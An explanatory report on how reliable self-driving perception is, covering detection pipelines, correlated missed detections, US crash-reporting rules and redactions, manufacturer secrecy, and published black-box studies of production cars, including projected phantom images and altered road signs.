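# The reliability of self-driving perception and the evidence needed to call it safe

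## How a car perceives the road, and what reliable means

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems steer and brake according to a computed picture of the road. The perception system, which consists of the sensors and the software that detect, classify and locate what is around the car, rebuilds that picture many times a second. If a truck is missing from the picture, the rest of the software cannot respond to it. Engineers and regulators disagree about how reliable the picture has to be and what evidence would show it, partly because "reliable" can describe a network that labels photographs well or a car that rarely hits anything, and the two are only loosely related.

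The importance of reliable perception also depends on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard usually used to classify these systems, defines levels from 0 to 5. In driver assistance (Level 2), the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must supervise at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a human must take over on request. In automated driving (Level 4), the system drives without human supervision within stated limits, as in a robotaxi. From Level 3 upward, the standard counts avoiding crashes as part of the system's job. If a Level 2 car fails to detect a truck, the driver is supposed to notice it, but a robotaxi has no one in the driver's seat to do so.

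### From sensor to brake

A car approaching a broken-down truck in its lane at 100 km/h can sense it with cameras, lidar and radar. The cameras record the truck as a patch of pixels. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, producing a cluster of points in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves and gives a coarser outline, but it measures speed directly. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) notes that every sensor does worse at long range, because a distant object fills fewer pixels and returns fewer lidar points. Dark surfaces weaken lidar further, and metal can disturb radar.

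A detector, usually a neural network, then processes one snapshot of this data, called a frame. It outputs a list of boxes around possible objects, each with a class (such as "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Designers set a detection threshold, and the software ignores every box that scores below it. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, ran five public detectors on images of a stop sign at the US standards institute NIST, with the threshold at 0.20, and counted any lower score as zero. At that setting, the software would discard a truck that scored 0.19, and later stages would not receive it. A lower threshold would keep the truck but would probably also let through some false detections, such as shadows and billboards.

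A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. It estimates that the truck is stationary and keeps tracking it for a while if the detector misses it. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine misses in a row, which takes just under a second at ten frames a second. Fusion software merges data from the different sensors, so a second sensor can detect a truck that the first missed, but only if it does not fail for the same reason. Prediction software then estimates where everything will move over the next few seconds, a planner computes a path and a speed, and the brakes receive a command.

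All this has to happen while there is still road left. For a speed *s* in km/h, a reaction time *r* in seconds and a friction coefficient *f*, Vassilev and colleagues calculate the distance in metres that a car needs for a comfortable stop:

stopping distance = (*s* × *r*) / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*)

At 30 miles an hour, with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). For the car in the example, travelling at 100 km/h, the same formula gives 81 metres and 188 metres. On a wet road, the detector therefore has to score the truck above the threshold from nearly 190 metres away, quite possibly through rain. In the NIST experiments, run mostly in simulation, fog and low sun hurt the detectors most, and performance fell with distance.

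### One network instead of a chain

Engineers call this chain of separate stages a modular design. The alternative is a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data into driving commands, with no fixed boundary between perceiving and planning. Such a network needs no detection threshold, so a faint trace of a truck can still slow the car. However, it may not produce a list of detected objects to inspect. Without that list, testers cannot count missed detections, and when the car fails to brake, nobody can easily tell whether the network missed the truck or detected it and responded badly.

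In practice companies mix the two approaches. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* disputes the common belief that Tesla uses end-to-end networks while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relies on handwritten rules. Waymo has published a research model, EMMA, that maps camera images directly to planned paths, objects and road layout, although its researchers conceded that weak spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements were obstacles to deployment. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which engineers train the system as a whole, but it still produces objects and road elements in a structured form that other software can check. In a single-network design, the check would have to be based on the driving itself.

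Waymo presents this as a safety advantage. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, warned that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, since even the best AI models hallucinate. He has a commercial interest in that view, because Waymo's newer rivals hope for such a shortcut, but these networks are in fact difficult to inspect.

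### What counts as an error

A perception system can fail to report a real object (a missed detection) or report one that is not there (a false detection). Piazzoni and colleagues add misclassification and errors in measured properties such as position and size. A missed detection is the worst of these. *TRIM* (2026), a proposal for monitoring lidar detectors while they run, describes a miss as a silent failure because the planner gets no sign that an object is missing. A false detection is easier to notice because it usually causes needless braking. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats false detections as a matter of comfort, not safety. That seems to understate the risk when a car brakes hard on a motorway with another vehicle close behind.

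Many false detections and missed objects have little effect on the driving. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measured a false detection by how much speed the car loses because of it, and a missed object by the hardest braking the car would need. They also measured the swerve needed to avoid a predicted collision. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they had chosen as critical. Other thresholds would give other percentages, and the researchers offer the measures as a way to sort failures, without claiming that they can replace tests of the whole car. Still, the result means that a raw error count is a poor guide to safety. A developer could halve the count by fixing errors involving parked cars across the street, and the car could still miss a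 stopped truck ahead.

Error rates also vary with conditions. *CODEI* (2025), a method for designing perception and planning together, treats the rates of missed and false detections as functions of factors such as the object's size and colour, the sensor's resolution and the weather. A single "miss rate" is therefore an average over the mix of conditions in the test. Manufacturers respond by restricting a system to its operating domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and light for which they designed it.

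The limits of that domain are hard to define. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran a public camera detector on about 8,750 images from real drives and used its mistakes to sort the driving conditions into ten clusters. The detector was reliable in a cluster of snowy city streets by day, but not in one of overcast city streets by day or one of clear nights with very dark images. Words like "snowy" and "overcast" evidently do not capture what causes a detector to fail. To exclude the two unreliable clusters, the researchers had to include measured brightness, contrast and clearness in the definition of the domain, and a car would have to measure these as it drove to stay within it.

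### From one network to the whole car

Model-level performance concerns the output of one neural network, while system-level performance concerns what the whole car displays or does. Salay and colleagues illustrate the difference with two sample claims from an earlier template for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The other is that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles. The template had no step that led from the first claim to the second.

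Feedback is one obstacle to measuring reliability. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) distinguishes offline tests, which score a network on stored images, from closed-loop tests, in which the network's output moves a simulated car and so changes the next image. Offline tests don't capture how a mistake affects later images. For example, when a car on the road drifts slightly to the left, its view changes slightly, and the network bases its next output on that changed view.

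The timing of errors also matters. Piazzoni and colleagues ran Apollo, the open driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They replaced its perception with the true positions of other vehicles, then deleted the vehicle ahead from some frames while the car followed it to a red light. They varied the detection rate (the share of frames that included the vehicle) and the length of the gaps, and ran each setting at least 30 times. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

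Short gaps can still be dangerous. When the researchers had a pedestrian cross the road, a perfect detector reported the pedestrian in every frame, but they broke the tracker's link between frames at random. As the chance of a break approached one half, the planner could no longer determine where the pedestrian was heading, and the car did not brake.

Even a brief failure to detect another vehicle can lead to a collision. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), failing to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The collisions happened after the vehicle was detected again, because the controller treated it as a new object.

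### Why misses come in runs

Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the detector misses the truck in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the truck in all 30 frames of a given second would be 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The tracker would bridge the isolated gaps, and the 1% miss rate would not be a concern.

But successive frames are far from independent, because a thirtieth of a second later the sun is in the same place and the truck has the same odd shape. Suppose instead that the detector handles 99 trucks in 100 without error and never detects the hundredth, which might have an unusual trailer. If all the trucks stay in view equally long, the miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the chance that a truck goes undetected for a whole second is now 1% as well.

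In an intermediate case, the overall miss rate is still 1%, but each miss has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, so the average gap lasts ten frames, or a third of a second. The chance that the detector misses every frame in a given second is then 0.01 × 0.9²⁹, or about 1 in 2,100. A test that scores each frame separately would give all of these detectors the same accuracy.

Salay and colleagues did this kind of calculation with measured numbers. They considered a stopped car ahead in city driving at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector working at ten frames a second. Using physics and simulation, they concluded that a crash requires at least 14 missed frames, nine before the tracker drops the car and five more with the brakes off. On a public dataset recorded in a small German city in clear summer daylight, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. Assuming that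 misses were independent and adding a margin for sampling error, they estimated the chance of a crash to be at most about 1 in 10,000 per encounter.

They also assumed one encounter every 500 metres, which gives up to one crash in roughly 5,000 kilometres from this hazard alone. This is an upper bound, because they counted every sequence with 14 or more misses as a crash. Much of it also reflects a lack of data. Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of the upper bound, although the detector missed cars slightly less often there (4.5% of frames against 5.2%). Only 67 test frames showed a crowded scene with a car ahead, so the margin of error was wide.

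Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the weak point is the assumption that misses are independent from frame to frame. They consider it fair for typical cars, but if the system misses an unusual car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too. If only one stopped vehicle in a thousand were like that, the risk per encounter would be ten times the ceiling they had calculated, while the 5% miss rate would barely change.

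### From a demonstration to a fleet

Deployment requires a bound on how often drives fail across all the conditions in the operating domain, but a demonstration shows only that a drive can succeed. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described this gap between demonstration and deployment in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took him for a ride through Palo Alto. The drive was perfect, and he thought the product was very close. More than a decade later, he still considered self-driving unfinished, though Waymo was by then carrying passengers without drivers.

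Karpathy calls what happens in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and he says that "every single nine is the same amount of work". He reckoned that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla. This is an engineer's recollection, and he did not say whether the percentages refer to drives, miles or something else. The claim of equal work may be optimistic unless a team's fleet or simulator grows with each nine. Each nine leaves a tenth as many failures, so the team needs ten times as much driving to find the same number of examples.

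The arithmetic of demonstrations is on his side, at any rate. A system that completes 90% of its drives will give a flawless demonstration nine times out of ten, and one that completes 99.99% will do so practically every time. A passenger who has had one flawless ride can hardly tell which of the two it was. In a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day, the first system would fail 10,000 times a day and the second ten times. (How many miles it would take to prove such a rate is a statistical problem of its own.)

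A hard demonstration does not make up for the small number, because a car that copes with a chaotic junction at night may still fail at a quiet one at noon. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an autopilot that passes a critical test also passes less critical ones, and whether one that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from the intermediate states. Most of the eight open autopilots tested lacked these properties. Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible under the current state of the art. Commercial systems may be more consistent than the open ones, but a manufacturer would have to show that separately, with more than one hard demonstration.

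## What manufacturers keep secret and what outsiders can see

Li and colleagues could run the same tests on eight autopilots because the code was open. Companies that sell driver assistance or run robotaxis don't publish the software in their cars, and they release little of the data those cars collect. Outsiders who want to know how often a particular model misses a stopped truck have to estimate it from the car's behaviour and whatever the company must tell a regulator.

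### What outsiders lack

The most important things outsiders can't see are the neural network's architecture (how its layers are arranged) and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). With both, a researcher could run the network on thousands of versions of one scene, moving a truck back a metre at a time or lowering the sun, and map where it fails. Without them, the researcher needs a real car and a real or dummy truck for every trial, or has to study a substitute model and hope that it fails in the same situations.

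With access to the training data, testers would know where to look for failures, since a detector tends to be weak on things that were rare in its training, such as an unusual trailer. They could also check whether a test was fair. If a company trained its network on the same junction or dummy pedestrian that a tester uses, a good result there is little evidence that the network works elsewhere.

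When a car drives towards a truck without braking, an outsider can't tell whether the detector scored the truck just below the detection threshold or gave it no score at all. In the first case the company could lower the threshold, but in the second it would probably have to retrain the network. The intermediate outputs (the boxes, scores and tracks that pass from one stage to the next) would show which happened, or whether the car detected the truck and made a planning mistake.

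Even professional testers have trouble accessing a car's internal signals. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. One, who worked for a testing service provider, described fitting cars with special equipment to read these signals, which can take considerable engineering effort before testing begins.

Crash reports show outsiders some of a system's failures, but not how often the car handled the same hazard or how often a driver took over just before an impact. Driving logs could supply both. They would also show whether missed frames tend to be consecutive, which was the weak point in the crash estimate by Salay and colleagues. Logs can also decide a lawsuit after a crash. In the case of a fatal collision at Key Largo, Florida, a hacker recovered data that Tesla later said it had held on its own servers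 all along, The Spokesman-Review reported.

Outsiders also lack the companies' internal test results. According to Song and colleagues, practitioners look at collisions, the range of scenarios covered, success and fault rates, human interventions and comfort. Without these results, outsiders don't know which scenarios a system failed before its release or which ones the company never tested. The results may be less conclusive than outsiders imagine, because the practitioners themselves found it hard to judge whether their evidence was comprehensive enough. The study's nine interviews, seven of them with the researchers' own contacts, can't represent the industry, but people who test these systems for a living have little reason to exaggerate that doubt.

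### Perception bought from a supplier

Even a carmaker may not have full access to the perception system in its cars. Many carmakers buy perception as a finished unit: a camera with a chip and software that outputs a list of objects. The carmaker can record that list and compare it with what was on the road, so it knows more than an outsider does. But unless its contract gives it access to the neural network, it can't retrain the detector or find out why the detector missed something.

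The list of companies that must report crashes to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives an idea of how large this layer of suppliers is. Besides the carmakers, the service list of NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) includes the parts suppliers Bosch, Continental, Aptiv, Magna and Denso, the camera-perception company Mobileye, and the chip companies Nvidia, Qualcomm and Ambarella. The list doesn't show which cars use their parts.

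Anyone generalising from a test needs to know which perception system the car used. Two brands may share a perception unit, so a fault found in one may also affect the other. One product name can also cover different systems. Tesla's first Autopilot cars used Mobileye's technology, but from late 2016 Tesla fitted its own. Crash reports don't necessarily help identify the system, because when a carmaker and a supplier are both responsible for reporting a crash, NHTSA needs a report from only one of them, unless the other has materially different information.

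### Software that changes after the test

Manufacturers also change the software after they sell the car, by sending updates over the internet. Retraining the detector to handle snow may also change its scores on clear days. Test results from last month may therefore apply to software that no customer still runs.

Software updates also let a manufacturer answer any bad result by saying that the new version has fixed the problem. Tesla partly made this argument during NHTSA's investigation of how its Full Self-Driving (FSD) system performs in poor visibility. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that, by Tesla's account, an update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes under review. NHTSA was not convinced that updates would have cured any defect, and found failures both before and after them. The agency could make that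 comparison because it can demand to know which version each car was running. An independent tester would have to repeat the test after every update.

Some regulators do not go that far. When the Dutch vehicle authority RDW was reviewing FSD for approval, Tesla objected to a meeting about its over-the-air updates. An RDW official replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the quality of the updates or the process behind them. This account comes from UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*, which relays reporting by Reuters and the website Electrek.

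### What anyone can see

Many cars show the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings on a dashboard display. This is the closest the public can get to seeing the perception system's output, and testers can use it for free. But the company designs the display for the driver, so it may smooth the picture, leave out objects that don't matter to the driver, or apply a different threshold from the planner's. If a truck never appears on the screen, that strongly suggests a missed detection, but even when one does appear, the planner may have received the detection too late.

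Outsiders can see a car's braking, steering and warnings, and safety ultimately depends on them. They show what the whole system did but don't reveal why.

Owner's manuals describe the conditions in which a manufacturer advises against using a system, which is often the closest it comes to publishing the operating domain. Guides for emergency crews can contain similar information. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for the Cybercab, a robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel or pedals, describes operation on highways, urban streets and rural roads, at different times of day and in moderate rain, fog or snow.

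Company publications can be more technical, but a paper on a research model such as Waymo's EMMA doesn't establish what the fleet runs. Some independent researchers also withhold the names of the car models they tested.

### The US crash-reporting order

The main public record of crashes involving these systems in the United States comes from the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in June 2021. Its third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. The order requires manufacturers of cars and equipment, and operators of automated vehicles, to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. NHTSA counts a failed attempt to switch the system on as engagement. The 30-second window means a company can't leave out a crash because the system handed control back just before the impact.

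| Most serious outcome of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Level 3 and above) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
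| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report only if the automated vehicle was the sole vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object |

Before June 2025, companies had one day to report serious crashes. They also had to report Level 2 crashes that led only to a tow-away, and automated-vehicle crashes even if the damage was below $1,000. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which a car under driver assistance hits a barrier and is towed away, if no one is injured and no airbag deploys. A drop in reported crashes after that date may therefore reflect the new rules.

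The count depends even more on what companies find out. A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, from its own vehicle data, a customer, a lawsuit or the news. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls this a significant weakness and gives the example of Ford's BlueCruise. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up that collection to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company technically able to monitor its cars to look for crashes and report them.

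NHTSA's present crash-reporting rule makes a company that collects little data look safer than one that collects a lot. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, relaying a Reuters report from late 2024, says Tesla accounted for more than 1,500 crashes and 40 of the 45 fatal ones. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Reuters that Tesla may have a disproportionate number of reports because it has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more real-time crash data. NHTSA also warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different details.

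According to the same Reuters report, Donald Trump's transition team recommended abolishing the order as "excessive" data collection. NHTSA instead kept it for three years from April 2025, with the lighter requirements. The agency has also announced plans to propose a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In 2026, NHTSA sought comments on extending the data collection for another three years.

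### The three fields that companies can withhold

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but it lets companies claim three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the narrative of the crash. To withhold a field, a company ticks a box beside it, then sends NHTSA a request with supporting reasons, which the agency can refuse. In the narrative, the company must also bracket the specific words it wants to withhold. NHTSA keeps the full text either way.

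NHTSA explicitly tells companies that it won't keep anything else on the form confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which the order cites, the US Supreme Court held that business information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. By refusing that assurance in advance, NHTSA weakens any later claim to secrecy.

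Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show why the three fields matter. In each, one in Florida and one in Arizona, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live motorway lane, another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph, but Tesla had blacked out all three fields.

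Without them, TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* points out, readers can't tell whether the cars were using Tesla's older Autopilot system or the more advanced FSD. They also can't tell why the cars stopped. A false detection could have made them brake for nothing, which would be a perception failure. But TechRadar also notes that a driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, in which case the system may have stopped the car deliberately. That would be a safety feature working as intended, though in a very dangerous place.

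The Washington Post sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain this kind of information about Tesla's crashes. By early April 2026, a federal judge in Washington had ruled mostly for Tesla and NHTSA. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found hardware and software versions and crash narratives confidential because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. The judge could not conclude that NHTSA had shown such harm for the operating-domain field.

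The operating-domain field is probably the least informative of the three for a system that drivers can switch on almost anywhere. The software version would be more useful because it would let outsiders check whether crashes of one type stop after an update. NHTSA could perhaps allow that check without naming versions by giving each one its own arbitrary code and using that code in every report.

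The ruling has not made the records noticeably more open. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson were still asking, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, what the public can learn from redacted federal records.

Investigation files can be more closed than the crash reports. In April 2026, Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's public page for the low-visibility investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In one such letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to protect everything the company had marked as confidential in a submission about 22 reported incidents. The public can therefore see that Tesla answered NHTSA's questions, but can learn very little about the answers.

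Lawsuits sometimes make more of these files available. Minsky (2026) reports in *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* that in July 2026 a Florida judge ruled that a Tesla engineer must disclose all publicly reported incidents in an internal database. The case concerns a crash that killed a driver and his 19-year-old passenger. Such an order helps the people who sued, but other researchers can see the material only if it becomes part of the public court record.

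### The case for secrecy

Companies say they keep data secret mainly because of competition. The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* describes a court motion in which Tesla argued that its crash data would let rivals "read ahead" in their own development by learning from Tesla's experience. Tesla also argued that competitors might draw speculative conclusions about the quality of its technology.

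The first argument has some force, because a rival that could match every crash to a software version would learn which problems Tesla had solved and roughly when. It is much weaker for the plain facts of a collision, which police often record anyway. Redaction seems more likely to encourage speculative conclusions than to prevent them, as the two motorway crashes show. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential.

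Robotaxi companies have made the competitive argument too. In January 2022 Waymo sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application in response to a public records request. The disputed passages included how the cars handle emergencies and what they do if they leave their operating domain. The following month a Sacramento court granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages from the public, though the DMV had the full application throughout. Waymo has since published a good deal about its safety methods and crash record, deciding for itself what to disclose and how.

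Security is a better reason for withholding the detector's weights than for withholding crash narratives. An attacker with the weights can calculate which small change to a stop sign would lower the detector's score the most. A narrative gives an attacker less precise information, although an exact account of what made a car stop suddenly on a motorway might help someone cause it again.

Privacy matters most for logs and video, which can show faces, number plates and the route to someone's home. NHTSA already withholds personal identifying information from the crash reports, as Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains. Electrek's matching shows that a determined reader can still connect a report to a particular death, but publishing the software version would add little to that risk.

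These objections to publication have much less force against disclosure to a regulator, or to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. NHTSA already has considerable power to see what the public can't. Its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) required the company to provide the technical basis for its certification that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. A Tesla officer had to answer under oath, and anyone who falsifies or withholds information risks up to 15 years in prison. UA.News reports that Tesla replied and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. NHTSA's chief counsel can agree or require a public version.

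Confidential disclosure depends on how well the recipients examine the data, and they can examine only what they ask for and what the company has recorded. Tesla has acknowledged that gaps in its data may have led it to report too few crashes. According to UA.News, Tesla pressed the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, to accept Tesla's own test reports instead of tests with an inspector present, and RDW proposed monitoring some of the tests remotely. RDW told Reuters that its dealings with manufacturers don't affect the independence or thoroughness of its assessments. Outsiders can't verify this, because RDW withholds its FSD test data, citing Tesla's trade secrets.

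Outsiders had more information about Tesla's own European study of FSD. Seven road-safety researchers analysed its methodology for Reuters and pointed to its small sample and indirect measures, such as hard braking, honking and the use of turn signals. They concluded that the data do not prove that FSD prevents crashes or deaths. For this they needed to know how Tesla had done the study, information that would be of little use to a competitor.

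## Black-box experiments on production cars

Researchers who can't read a car's software can still run black-box tests, in which they control what is in front of the car's camera and record what the car does. They might put up a road sign and note whether its symbol appears on the dashboard, or whether the car brakes. Then they change one property of the sign, keep everything else the same, and repeat the trial. If the result changes, that property affects the software's behavior. Enough of these comparisons can reveal parts of a design that the manufacturer has never described.

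Many of these tests use road signs. Cars often display the signs they recognise, so testers can check the result without driving at anything solid. But a system that reads speed limits well may still miss a stopped truck. Most of the researchers work in computer security and test signs or images designed to deceive the system, so their success rates don't estimate how often a car misreads ordinary signs.

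### Changing one property at a time

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera with a small display that a driver can add to an existing car. The unit warns the driver and shows speed limits, but doesn't steer or brake. They projected speed-limit signs onto a white screen and drove a Renault Captur towards it at about 25 km/h. Between experiments, they changed the sign's colour, shape, size or number, how long it was visible, or the time of day.

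The unit recognised the sign in every colour scheme tested, even black and white. The researchers also tried seven wrong shapes, including a triangle and a star, and the unit recognised none of them. They inferred that it classifies signs by shape and ignores colour. *bAdvertisement* (2022), a later study of the same unit, also concluded that it ignores colour, and added that it ignores context, because it accepted a printed advertisement as a genuine traffic sign.

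The test can't show whether the software discards colour or the camera records little of it, since the display would look the same either way.

The experiment with numbers came closest to revealing how the unit works. Nassi and colleagues projected 21 speed limits, most of them values that no real sign would show. The unit displayed 60 for a sign that read 69, 70 for 71, 80 for 88, and 110 for both 180 and 190. This suggests that the software chooses the closest match from a fixed list of possible limits. The researchers concluded that the unit doesn't ignore impossible limits, but the display stayed blank for 15 of the 21 signs. A detection threshold could explain why some signs produced a reading and others didn't, but the test can't confirm this because the display doesn't show confidence scores.

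### Flashed images and a braking car

The unit also recognised a sign visible for only a tenth of a second. Shorter projections failed, which the researchers attributed to the camera's frame rate. In 2020, a team with several of the same members tried brief images on a car that acts on what it detects. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 and two hardware generations of the Tesla Model X.

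The researchers varied how long an image was visible and recorded how often each system reacted to it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), summarising an article in Wired, reports that 0.42 seconds was enough for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. A human driver could easily overlook or dismiss an image that brief. When the team showed a stop sign for about half a second in a video advertisement on a roadside screen, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car.

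In another trial, on a closed road, the researchers projected a pedestrian onto the ground. A Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph braked to 14 mph. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but these could not have detected a flat image, so a camera detection was evidently enough to make the car brake. That may have been a deliberate choice, because a car that waits for two sensors to agree will sometimes brake too late for a real pedestrian.

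Paint or stickers on the road can also mislead a car. *MobilBye* mentions a study in which small stickers on the ground led a car on autopilot into the opposite lane. The study was probably Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2019 research on Tesla's Autopilot.

These early studies showed that errors known from laboratory networks also occur in finished products and can affect the brakes and steering. But each study covered only one or two products, so nobody could tell whether other cars had the same weaknesses.

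### Altered signs on four recent cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared four production car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented and labelled C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether altered signs that fool open models also fool the secret software in cars, a property called transfer. They chose three published methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed patterns to hide a sign from a detector. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt all three methods in consultation with them. The rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original teams' test models. The researchers then used each method with two open detectors, YOLO v5 and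 Faster R-CNN, as substitutes for the cars' software, producing six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph signs.

The researchers ran the tests on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each pass began about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the car's detection range, and the car drove past at 5 mph. They counted an alteration as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. They made three passes for each combination of car and altered sign. They also tested the unaltered signs, which every car displayed on every pass.

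| Car | Sign | Altered signs that stayed hidden | Car still stored an ordinary sign after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, each on all three passes. In the original papers, patterns made for one model had fooled other models 51.6% of the time on average. Those rates also didn't predict which method would work on the cars. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate of the three methods, 18.9%, yet C2 failed to detect one of its signs on all three passes. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but it failed against all four models here.

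The 6.67% is an average over four cars, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. For C2 and stop signs, a third of the altered signs worked. The average is also hard to compare with the 51.6%, because the earlier papers generally counted frames in which a detector missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole passes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a similar gap in earlier research, where attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

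### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues noticed that C2, C3 and C4 displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, although the cars must have detected it earlier. C2 also kept a stop sign on its display until it had passed the sign. The software must have been storing detections rather than updating the display frame by frame.

To find out how long each car kept a sign, the researchers parked the car, showed it an ordinary sign for one to three seconds and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in every trial, even after 60 seconds. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, and C2's stop sign disappeared there. C1 didn't keep the sign in any trial.

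An ordinary tracker can't explain this, because trackers typically keep a lost object for three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues inferred that the three cars store a sign's type and position and delete them after passing it. They call this "spatial memorization".

The evidence that the software stores the sign's position is strong. A timer alone would not explain why the speed limit appeared just as the car reached the place where the sign had stood. A digital map can't be responsible, since no map would include a temporary sign on a car park roof. The evidence that the memory has no time limit is weaker, because the longest wait was 60 seconds and the researchers would not have noticed a limit of two minutes. Such a limit would rarely matter in normal traffic, where a car usually passes a sign within seconds of detecting it.

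### Why faking a sign is easier than hiding one

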